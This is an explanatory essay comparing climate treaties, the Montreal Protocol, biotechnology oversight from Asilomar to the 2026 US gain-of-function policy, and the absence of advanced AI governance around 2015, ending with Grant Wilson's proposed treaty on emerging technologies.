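The Paris Agreement of December 2015 dropped internationally negotiated targets. Its members agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but each decides for itself what to contribute. The agreement works in a five-year loop:

- Every country submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, which should go further than its last one.
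- It reports its emissions and its progress every two years, and outside experts review the report.
- All members then take stock of their collective progress, for the first time in 2023, and the result is meant to inform the next pledges.

Countries are legally required to submit a pledge but not to achieve it. The compliance committee can advise them but cannot punish them. The agreement contains no binding emission targets partly because President Obama would have needed the Senate's approval to join one that did. Rhodes and Kemp place climate among the global risks that international law covers inadequately, because its institutions often lack clear means of enforcement.

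Even the duty to submit targets on time has been hard to uphold. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that only 60 of 193 members had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement's notice period delayed it until 4 November 2020, and the country rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States is also due to leave the 1992 convention itself in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). No other country has followed. Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) reports that André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian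 diplomat who presided over the 2025 talks, sees this as proof that the regime has grown stronger. It is good evidence that the agreement can survive the loss of its second-largest emitter, although countries give up little by staying because they set their own targets.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments can use factory and customs records instead of measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators.

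The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required members to cut their CFC consumption in stages to half its 1986 level, which would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. Three other features of the protocol allowed it to grow.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members starting on 1 January 1990. Members later also had to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports from them of some products containing the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the bans by proving that it met the controls anyway.

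Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the controls. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its committee. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Nearly half of that was left over from earlier years.

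Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* allows members to tighten controls on chemicals it already lists, through decisions called adjustments. Proposals must be sent to members at least six months before the meeting, and the decision must be based on the treaty's own scientific, environmental and technical assessments. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members. The new controls bind every member six months after the official notice, including those that voted against them, without ratification by national parliaments. A member that cannot accept the new controls has to leave the treaty.

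Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries used both procedures in London in June 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect within nine months. The London amendment, which added other chemicals and the fund, took more than two years to do so. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records a similarly short wait for a later round of adjustments.

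| Decision | Agreed | In force | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | June 1990 | March 1991 | All members |
| London amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | Countries that ratified |
| 1995 adjustments to the main lists | December 1995 | August 1996 | All members |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | Countries that ratified |
| Kyoto's second round of targets | December 2012 | 31 December 2020 | Countries that ratified |
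| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | Countries that joined |

The Kyoto Protocol's second round of targets covered 2013 to 2020 but took legal effect only on the last day of that period. The Paris Agreement took effect quickly, but it asked countries to accept only targets they chose themselves.

Scientific findings also lead more directly to new rules in the ozone regime. Panels of experts report at least every four years, and governments do not approve the scientific summary line by line. For the 2026 assessment, the timetable from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, schedules second drafts for January, a review meeting on the executive summary for July and the full report by the end of December. A separate panel, with many members from industry, advises on which uses of a chemical have a workable substitute. Member governments can then tighten a control at their next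 annual meeting. The IPCC's reports inform climate talks, which have no comparable procedure for turning a finding into an obligation.

### Results

The IPCC has estimated that all greenhouse gases emitted in 1990 had the warming effect of about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. UNEP's latest *Emissions Gap Report*, which Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) summarises, gives 58.4 billion tonnes for 2025. This is slightly less than in 2024, but the difference is too small to show that emissions have peaked, and fossil fuel emissions still rose.

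| UNEP's scenario (2026) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C |
| Countries also carry out their pledges | 2.6°C |
| Countries also reach their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

A year earlier, UNEP had expected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries carried out their pledges. The projection rose because the American pledge no longer counted and UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions. The United States also had by far the largest increase in emissions in 2025, at 133 million tonnes. That was 70% of the total increase among countries whose emissions rose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

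Current pledges would cut emissions to 11–15% below their 2025 level by 2035, well short of the 45% required by the path with the smallest overshoot of the 1.5°C goal, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

The regime may still have achieved something despite these figures. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected around 3–3.5°C of warming this century, and its projections have since fallen. But the price of solar panels and batteries also fell sharply over that period, partly because of subsidies that Germany and China would probably have paid without Paris, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement.

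The ozone record is much clearer. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5% of controlled ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the amount of these substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

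The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since 1979, and Ozone Secretariat (2026) attributes its size mainly to unusually strong polar winds. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000, according to a NASA scientist in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

Cheating and loopholes exist here too. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) describes unexpected emissions of several controlled gases. Scientists noticed that one of them, CFC-11, was declining more slowly in the air than reports of near-zero production implied, and traced much of the excess to eastern China. The emissions fell after they published the results. The protocol also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Reimann, Western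 and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape and that production would decline. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected.

### Why ozone did better

A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, with the American firm DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's supply, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. This difference matters a great deal for monitoring, but less for control than it seems, because fossil fuel extraction is fairly concentrated too. The researcher Richard Heede traced 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions up to 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. DuPont's market position set it apart from these producers. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the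 replacements, while a coal company has no comparable second product.

Substitutes are the most popular explanation, but for many uses no good substitute was on sale in 1987. DuPont had said it could develop some within a few years if regulation made them worth selling. The protocol created a market for them, though some early substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. So substitutes do not have to exist before a treaty, but companies must be able to develop them quickly at a tolerable price. Solar and wind power now meet that test for much of the world's electricity. Substitutes are harder to develop for steel, cement and aviation, and power stations last for decades. Cheap alternatives have slowed the growth of emissions but have not yet reversed it.

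Cost probably explains the most. In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency had expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the country would have gained well over $1 trillion in benefits. The United States, the largest CFC user, was therefore better off cutting whatever others did, so it faced no prisoner's dilemma. For Kyoto, a prominent estimate was $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. The climate figures are much more debatable, because later studies put the damage from each tonne of emissions far higher. But most of the benefit of one country's carbon cuts goes to other countries, so each country still has an incentive to leave the work to others.

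The trade bans gave countries with less to gain from the treaty a reason to join. The economist Scott Barrett gives the bans much of the credit for the treaty's universal membership, since a country outside would lose its suppliers and export markets. South Korea probably joined for this reason. China and India, however, stayed out until members agreed to create the fund, so money seems to have mattered at least as much to them. The threat was believable because members were giving up CFCs anyway and lost little by refusing to trade in them. A similar ban for carbon would affect almost everything countries trade. In January 2026, the European Union began applying a narrower measure, a charge on the carbon in imports such as steel and cement.

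Both regimes have covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. Kyoto covered them from 1997. Under its trading system, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were so valuable that some plants apparently made more refrigerant to have more waste to destroy. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which set binding schedules for rich and poor countries to cut HFCs, with support from the protocol's fund. The 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The chemicals and their makers were the same under both treaties, so the ozone regime's success is partly due to its rules and money, and not only to its easier problem. HFC-23 is still a problem under the Montreal Protocol. At their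 November 2026 meeting, members discussed a persistent gap between the emissions that countries report and those that scientists detect in the air. They asked the treaty's scientific panel for further analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

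## How was risky biotechnology governed by 2015?

By 2015, biotechnology had a weapons treaty, a treaty on trade in modified organisms, and several layers of national rules, some nearly 40 years old. Nobody had designed these as one system. Whether a scientist needed permission to make a virus more dangerous depended on the country, the virus and the funder. US policy had the widest influence, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

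### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified bacterium could escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. The committee could not enforce the request, but as far as is known, researchers complied.

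About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records their agreement that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment, ranging from the ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory, such as no eating or smoking, to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety did not depend only on physical barriers and careful procedures.

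The participants wanted to defer some experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, because no existing laboratory could contain them safely enough. They admitted they were partly guessing, since little was known about how laboratory bacteria fare outside the laboratory. They therefore wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in.

The statement was only advice. NIH turned it into guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Under the current version, which NIH (2026) summarises, an institution must register a biosafety committee with NIH and report serious accidents and violations within 30 days. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research it does, whoever pays for it.

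Few American universities could do without NIH grants, so they had to follow the guidelines even though no law required it. In 1981 NIH took grants away from Martin Cline, a California doctor who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without approval. Companies with no NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines, though many followed them voluntarily. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as most of the work turned out to be safer than scientists had feared.

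### Did scientists govern themselves?

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves, and the organisers of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles chose the same site. The case for this view is fairly good. Scientists noticed a possible danger before it had hurt anyone, stopped their own experiments and wrote rules that laboratories could follow, and no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA.

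Scientists governed themselves for only about two years before a government agency took over. They also faced pressure from politicians. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and it later passed its own law on such research. Congress considered more than a dozen bills, which many scientists lobbied against, and passed none. Critics conclude that Asilomar was partly a way to keep legislators out.

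Critics also point out that most of the people judging the risks wanted to do the research, and that the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. Defenders reply that a broader meeting would not have agreed on anything in four days. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* notes that the discussion was not secret, since policymakers and journalists attended.

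James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later dismissed its fears as groundless. Scientists couldn't have known at the time that the danger was low, so this doesn't count against their caution. But because the danger was low, Asilomar never tested whether scientists would keep to rules that demanded great sacrifices for decades.

Berg thought the approach had limits. He wrote in 2008 that scientists from public institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. I am more convinced by the narrower lesson that a small group of researchers can stop work quickly and write sensible rules, but that it took a funder to make those rules last.

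### Laboratory levels and controlled pathogens

Modern laboratories use four biosafety levels that resemble Asilomar's. Level 1 is for organisms that do not normally make healthy people ill, and level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola, which researchers handle in sealed cabinets or full-body suits. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describe the levels in a manual that most American laboratories follow. The manual is advisory, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The levels cover how to contain a pathogen but not whether to do the experiment at all.

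The Federal Select Agent Program, by contrast, has the force of law and covers private laboratories too. Anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on its list must register and accept inspections. Its weakness is that new pathogens are hard to add to the list. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that officials feared adding a new pathogen, such as the virus that causes COVID-19, would burden the clinics and testing laboratories fighting the outbreak with extra reporting and inspections. The law lets officials waive these requirements in an emergency, but for at most 60 days.

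### The weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It prohibits agents by purpose instead of listing them, so it covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. But the treaty has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The programme's projects included an antibiotic-resistant form of anthrax.

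The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a large organisation behind it. Rhodes and Kemp compared the two bodies in 2019:

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A small support unit | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Staff | 3 | About 500 |
| Annual budget of the organisation | No separate organisation | About €70 million |
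| Inspections | None | Regular inspections |

Part of the difference comes from the weapons. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and inspectors can weigh a declared stockpile and watch its destruction. Bacteria can grow from a single vial, in equipment that also makes vaccines. An inspector could find nothing wrong at a factory and still not know what it would make the next month. Inspections have limits for chemicals too. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining the chemical treaty in 2013.

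Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol. The 2001 draft would have required them to declare their most relevant facilities, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made random visits to these sites and investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence programme. Both objections can be true when the same equipment has peaceful and military uses, because an inspector may learn a great deal about a legitimate process without being able to rule out an illegitimate one. Supporters answered that the protocol didn't have to catch every cheat, because having to hide a programme from visitors would make it slower,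 more expensive and riskier to run.

Other countries also had doubts about the draft, but the American decision ended the talks. The negotiators worked by consensus, and the other members did not want a protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. In December 2001 the United States also proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their meeting for a year. They did not set up a new working group until 2022, with verification among its topics.

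### Modified organisms and DNA orders

The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000, covers living modified organisms that cross borders. Before the first shipment of modified seeds for planting, for example, the importing country must receive notice and give its consent. It may refuse even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. Organisms for use inside a laboratory are exempt from this procedure. The United States never joined the protocol.

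In *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, Baum and Wilson (2013) argue that risky bioengineering doesn't fit neatly under either the biological weapons ban or the Cartagena Protocol. A laboratory that makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it has a peaceful purpose, so it does not break the weapons ban. If the virus never leaves the building, the Cartagena Protocol doesn't require anyone's consent, even though an accidental release could kill people in every country.

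Researchers can also order custom-made DNA from companies, so they may not need to obtain a dangerous organism first. In 2009 several of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens and to check the customer's identity. The US government published similar guidance in 2010. Both the agreement and the guidance were voluntary. The consortium estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's production capacity, so a customer they turned away could try companies outside it. Screening also costs money, which puts companies that do it at a disadvantage.

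In 2024 the White House used grant conditions to strengthen this layer too. Its framework set requirements for where federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA. A year later President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

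### The bird flu experiments

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. NIH funded the research. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

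The teams had followed the biosafety rules, but the wider argument over whether to do the work began only when they tried to publish it. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US advisory committee, recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It reversed that recommendation in March 2012 after reviewing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full that year. Meanwhile, leading flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work. As at Asilomar, their moratorium had no legal force. It was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

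In 2014 US government laboratories had several accidents. CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they were dead, and researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a government cold room. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made assurances about containment harder to believe. On 17 October the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the decision surprised many researchers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had warned about these experiments, called it excellent news.

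The pause had many gaps, which the U.S. Government (2014) set out in answers to researchers' questions:

- It covered three groups of viruses, so similar experiments on other pathogens could continue.
- Work under existing government contracts stopped, but researchers with existing grants only had to be asked to stop.
- Privately funded researchers also received only a request, and the pause did not reach other countries' funders.
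- Agency heads could make exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

NIH wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that the funding pause might affect. It did not know how many were affected, because that depended on predicting what each experiment would do to a virus. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that the agency had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause.

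The government had planned to finish its review within a year, but the pause lasted more than three years. The advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. On 19 December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, published its new framework and NIH lifted the pause.

### The 2017 framework

The framework covered research on any pathogen if scientists were likely to make or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines this as a pathogen that people have made more transmissible or more harmful, and that is likely both to spread uncontrollably among humans and to cause serious illness or death. NIH first judged a proposal's scientific merit. If the research was likely to involve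 making or using such a pathogen, experts from several fields then reviewed its risks and benefits for HHS and made a nonbinding recommendation before NIH decided whether to fund it.

HHS had examined only three proposals under this review by January 2023, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. GAO's audit suggests that an unclear standard kept the number low, though such research may also have been rare. The framework applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had not explained what that meant, so the agencies funding the research decided for themselves which proposals to send. GAO also found that HHS had little oversight of privately funded work.

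In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy to replace the framework. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had already prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and NIH suspended the affected projects in June. The new policy was due in early September 2025 but came out on 28 July 2026. Reason (2025) quotes a critic who saw no practical reason for missing the deadline.

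*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making a vaccine less effective and recreating an extinct pathogen. Agencies can fund research that might lead to such an outcome only after a single government-wide review body has checked that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research.

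| | 2014 pause | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | Any biological agent or toxin, including those that harm animals or crops |
| Whose money | All federal agencies | HHS | All federal agencies |
| Main rule | No new funding | Review before funding | Ban, with outside review of uncertain cases |
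| Privately funded research | Voluntary pause | Not covered | Annual reports from institutions with federal life-science funding |

Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding. These checks are much stronger than those in the 2017 framework. The policy does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern, but the White House will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

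Microbiologists and their critics disagree about whether a ban is wise. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the breadth of the banned categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. It would prefer spending on safer laboratories and training. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the breadth because no list can cover everything that biologists will learn to do.

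In a 2023 audit, GAO reported that this type of research had helped produce influenza vaccines. Its 2026 audit examined the benefits more closely and found that experts disagree on how far the riskiest work has directly led to vaccines or treatments, but broadly agree that it can endanger the public.

The new policy's wording also leaves much to judgement, as "reasonably anticipated" did. It defines potential as a non-trivial likelihood in the eyes of relevant experts, which is only somewhat clearer than no definition. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous. Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance in November 2026. Research that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous stays paused until NIH has its own requirements in place.

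NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend them from recombinant DNA to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens. The rules would cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. A company that takes no federal money would still not be subject to the biosafety rules or the funding ban, and the government acknowledges that stopping dangerous research nationwide would require a new law.

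## How did AI, climate and biotechnology governance compare around 2015, and what was proposed to close the gap?

By the end of 2015, climate and biotechnology each had binding treaties, while advanced AI had none. Climate and biotechnology governance also had gaps, but in different areas.

| Around 2015 | Climate | Biotechnology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Framework convention, Kyoto Protocol, Paris Agreement | Biological Weapons Convention, Cartagena Protocol | None |
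| Scientific assessment body | IPCC | National advisory boards only | None |
| National regulator | Environment agencies | In the US, the Select Agent Program and NIH | None for AI as such |
| Measurable quantity to control | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | None; lists of pathogens and four laboratory levels | None agreed |
| Reporting or verification | National reports, which outside experts review | Inspections of US laboratories with listed pathogens; none under the weapons treaty | None |
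| Funding | About $10 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund alone | Public research grants with safety conditions | About $7 million in safety grants, plus companies' own spending |
| Power to stop an activity | National governments only | Governments could withhold grants or close some laboratories | In practice, only the developer and its owners |

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which is unusual for a weapons treaty, partly because governments thought they were giving up little in 1972. The United States had renounced its biological weapons three years earlier, and many military officers considered germs too slow and unpredictable for battle. When members later tried to add inspections, the overlap with peaceful research made agreement much harder. The climate treaties lack effective penalties because a country that objects can withdraw, as Canada did from the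 Kyoto Protocol.

Governments had clearer power to stop dangerous activity in biotechnology than in AI or climate, and it came from funding rather than a treaty. The US government could pause virus experiments in 2014 because it funded them. It would have had little funding to withhold from the leading AI developers, since Google funded DeepMind and private donors had pledged to fund OpenAI.

### Why AI's column was empty

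Some explanations for the lack of AI rules apply to almost any global risk. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the UK government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) point to free-riding and future generations' lack of a political voice. Climate change had both problems, but countries still agreed on a treaty to address it.

Five other explanations are more specific. A rough test of each is whether it also applied to climate in 1985, seven years before the first climate treaty, and to DNA research in 1974, two years before NIH issued its guidelines.

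| Possible explanation | AI in 2015 | Climate in 1985 | DNA research in 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure of danger | Yes | No | Yes |
| No visible harm of the feared kind | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Experts disagreed | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Private developers | Yes, at the largest projects | Partly; many energy companies were state-owned | No |
| Danger seemed distant | Yes | Yes | No |

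The absence of visible harm explains very little of why AI governance lagged behind the other two fields. Recombinant DNA had not hurt anyone in 1974, and in 1985 scientists could not yet confidently tell man-made warming from natural variation.

Beckstead and Ord compare two attempts to find out what AI researchers believed, which showed that experts disagreed. In February 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened about 20 leading researchers. Those who discussed the long term doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. In 2012, Müller and Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and 29 replied. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2050, and an 8% chance that the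 result would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

Beckstead and Ord have limited confidence in both results. The panel included no representatives of those worried about AI and gave no reasons for its doubts. The survey had few respondents, and skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. They conclude that nobody could rule out a real risk, which justified further investigation.

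Biologists also disagreed in 1974 but still paused their experiments. Climate scientists agreed in 1985 that serious warming was possible, but disagreed about how much and how soon. The IPCC narrowed some of these disagreements after 1988. So a lack of consensus can be a result of having no assessment body, as well as a reason not to create one.

More importantly, AI had no measure comparable to those used for climate, where scientists had tracked carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958 and negotiators could write targets in tonnes. DNA research had no such measure either, and the scientists at Asilomar matched containment to a rough estimate of risk. That was good enough because most of the work took place in university laboratories that depended on one funder.

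Distance in time also affected AI governance differently from climate governance. In 1985 the worst effects of warming seemed decades away, but the emissions that caused them were already happening, so governments had something to limit. In 2015 dangerous general AI did not exist, and there was no activity that everyone recognised as the start of it.

No single explanation is enough, but a combination works better. DNA research lacked a measure of danger, but it had a dominant funder and experiments that could begin at once. Climate change had distant harms and many private polluters, but anyone could count its main cause. AI had neither a quantity to count nor a funder that controlled the field. Three cases can't prove this account, and other differences, such as public pressure, may also have mattered.

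AI governance was also young, as general AI had only begun to attract wide political attention around 2014. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) recounts that experts recognised a serious risk from man-made climate change in the 1950s, decades before the IPCC was created. Even the protocol against blinding laser weapons, a modest change to the law of war, took 12 years to enter into force after a government first proposed it in 1986.

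### Wilson's treaty for three technologies

The most detailed plan for filling the gap predates most of that attention. *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013) proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and AI. Grant Wilson, a law graduate at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute who wrote the paper, considered bioengineering an immediate danger and the other two future ones.

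Wilson wanted every country to join the treaty because researchers can move abroad. When the United States considered banning human cloning, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan. Wilson also expected competition between countries to weaken safety. He covered the three technologies in one treaty because he expected them to merge, for instance in an AI that designs organisms. Countries could also extend a broad treaty to new dangers later without restarting negotiations.

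Nearly every part of the plan has a model in existing law:

| Part | What it would do | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Binding precaution | Require states to act before the science is certain | The treaty on trade in endangered species (CITES) |
| Body of experts | Issue rules, permits and bans | US Environmental Protection Agency |
| Voting | Let a majority or two-thirds of members change the treaty for all | Montreal Protocol |
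| Courts | Hear citizens' complaints about catastrophic risks | European Court of Human Rights |
| Public participation | Admit observers, invite comments, publish yearly safety reports | CITES |
| Rules for scientists | Require training and the reporting of unethical colleagues | US state bar associations |
| Laboratory controls | Require registration, notice of risky work and open records | US registration of food plants |
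| Publication review | Remove dangerous details from papers | A proposal by the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy |

The treaty depends on its version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before they have proof. The climate convention contains a weak version: members should not use uncertainty as a reason for delay, but nothing obliges them to act. Wilson's version would work in steps:

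1. The experts find "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeds the acceptable level.
2. All members must then apply the measures the experts choose, which could include a ban until further research.
3. The technology's supporters have to answer the concern before they can continue.

When nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, the experts would identify precautions against the worst case, and states would have to take them if the cost was modest. Wilson's example for AI is an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that controls weapons.

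The proposed courts were a response to the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. CERN's own scientists assessed the danger, and outsiders failed to get meaningful oversight by suing. American judges generally admit scientific evidence only if it is testable, and they consider whether other scientists accept it. Evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe is often neither testable nor widely accepted. Wilson therefore wanted judges with scientific training who would also hear minority opinions. For some activities, the developer would have to show that the risk was acceptable.

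The proposal would have closed several gaps in biotechnology governance. Its rules would have covered privately funded scientists and legally required the highest level of containment for the most dangerous pathogens. States would also have had to limit the number of high-risk laboratories to what their regulators could oversee.

The plan is much less detailed for AI. Laboratories above a "threshold of danger" would have to register, but Wilson left experts to define the threshold, and in 2013 they had no obvious way to do so. His rules on training, laboratory security and publication would also apply to AI, but most of his examples come from biology.

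The political obstacles were greater still. The biological weapons protocol that failed in 2001 would have required only declarations and visits. The experts in Wilson's proposed treaty could have banned a technology in every member state, and an objecting government would have needed the support of at least half of the other members to overrule them. A major power would probably have stayed out. The treaty had nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans to press such a country to join, since Wilson mentions exceptions to trade rules only in passing.

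Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, looked for an organisation that could host negotiations for such a treaty. The UN General Assembly was the usual place for global treaties, but only governments and certain UN bodies could put a subject on its agenda. The World Health Organization had produced one treaty, on tobacco, and AI was outside its remit. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, preferred non-binding texts, and the OECD had only 34 members. Wilson and Baum leaned towards a new body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. They also warned of "treaty fatigue", because some poor countries could not afford to administer more treaties and some rich ones did not want to pay for them.

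### Other designs

Several writers had suggested narrower institutions. Richard Posner, an American judge, wanted a federal board to review dangerous research projects and forbid any that put human survival at undue risk. The sociologist James Hughes preferred the usual arrangement for new technologies, in which national agencies cooperate across borders.

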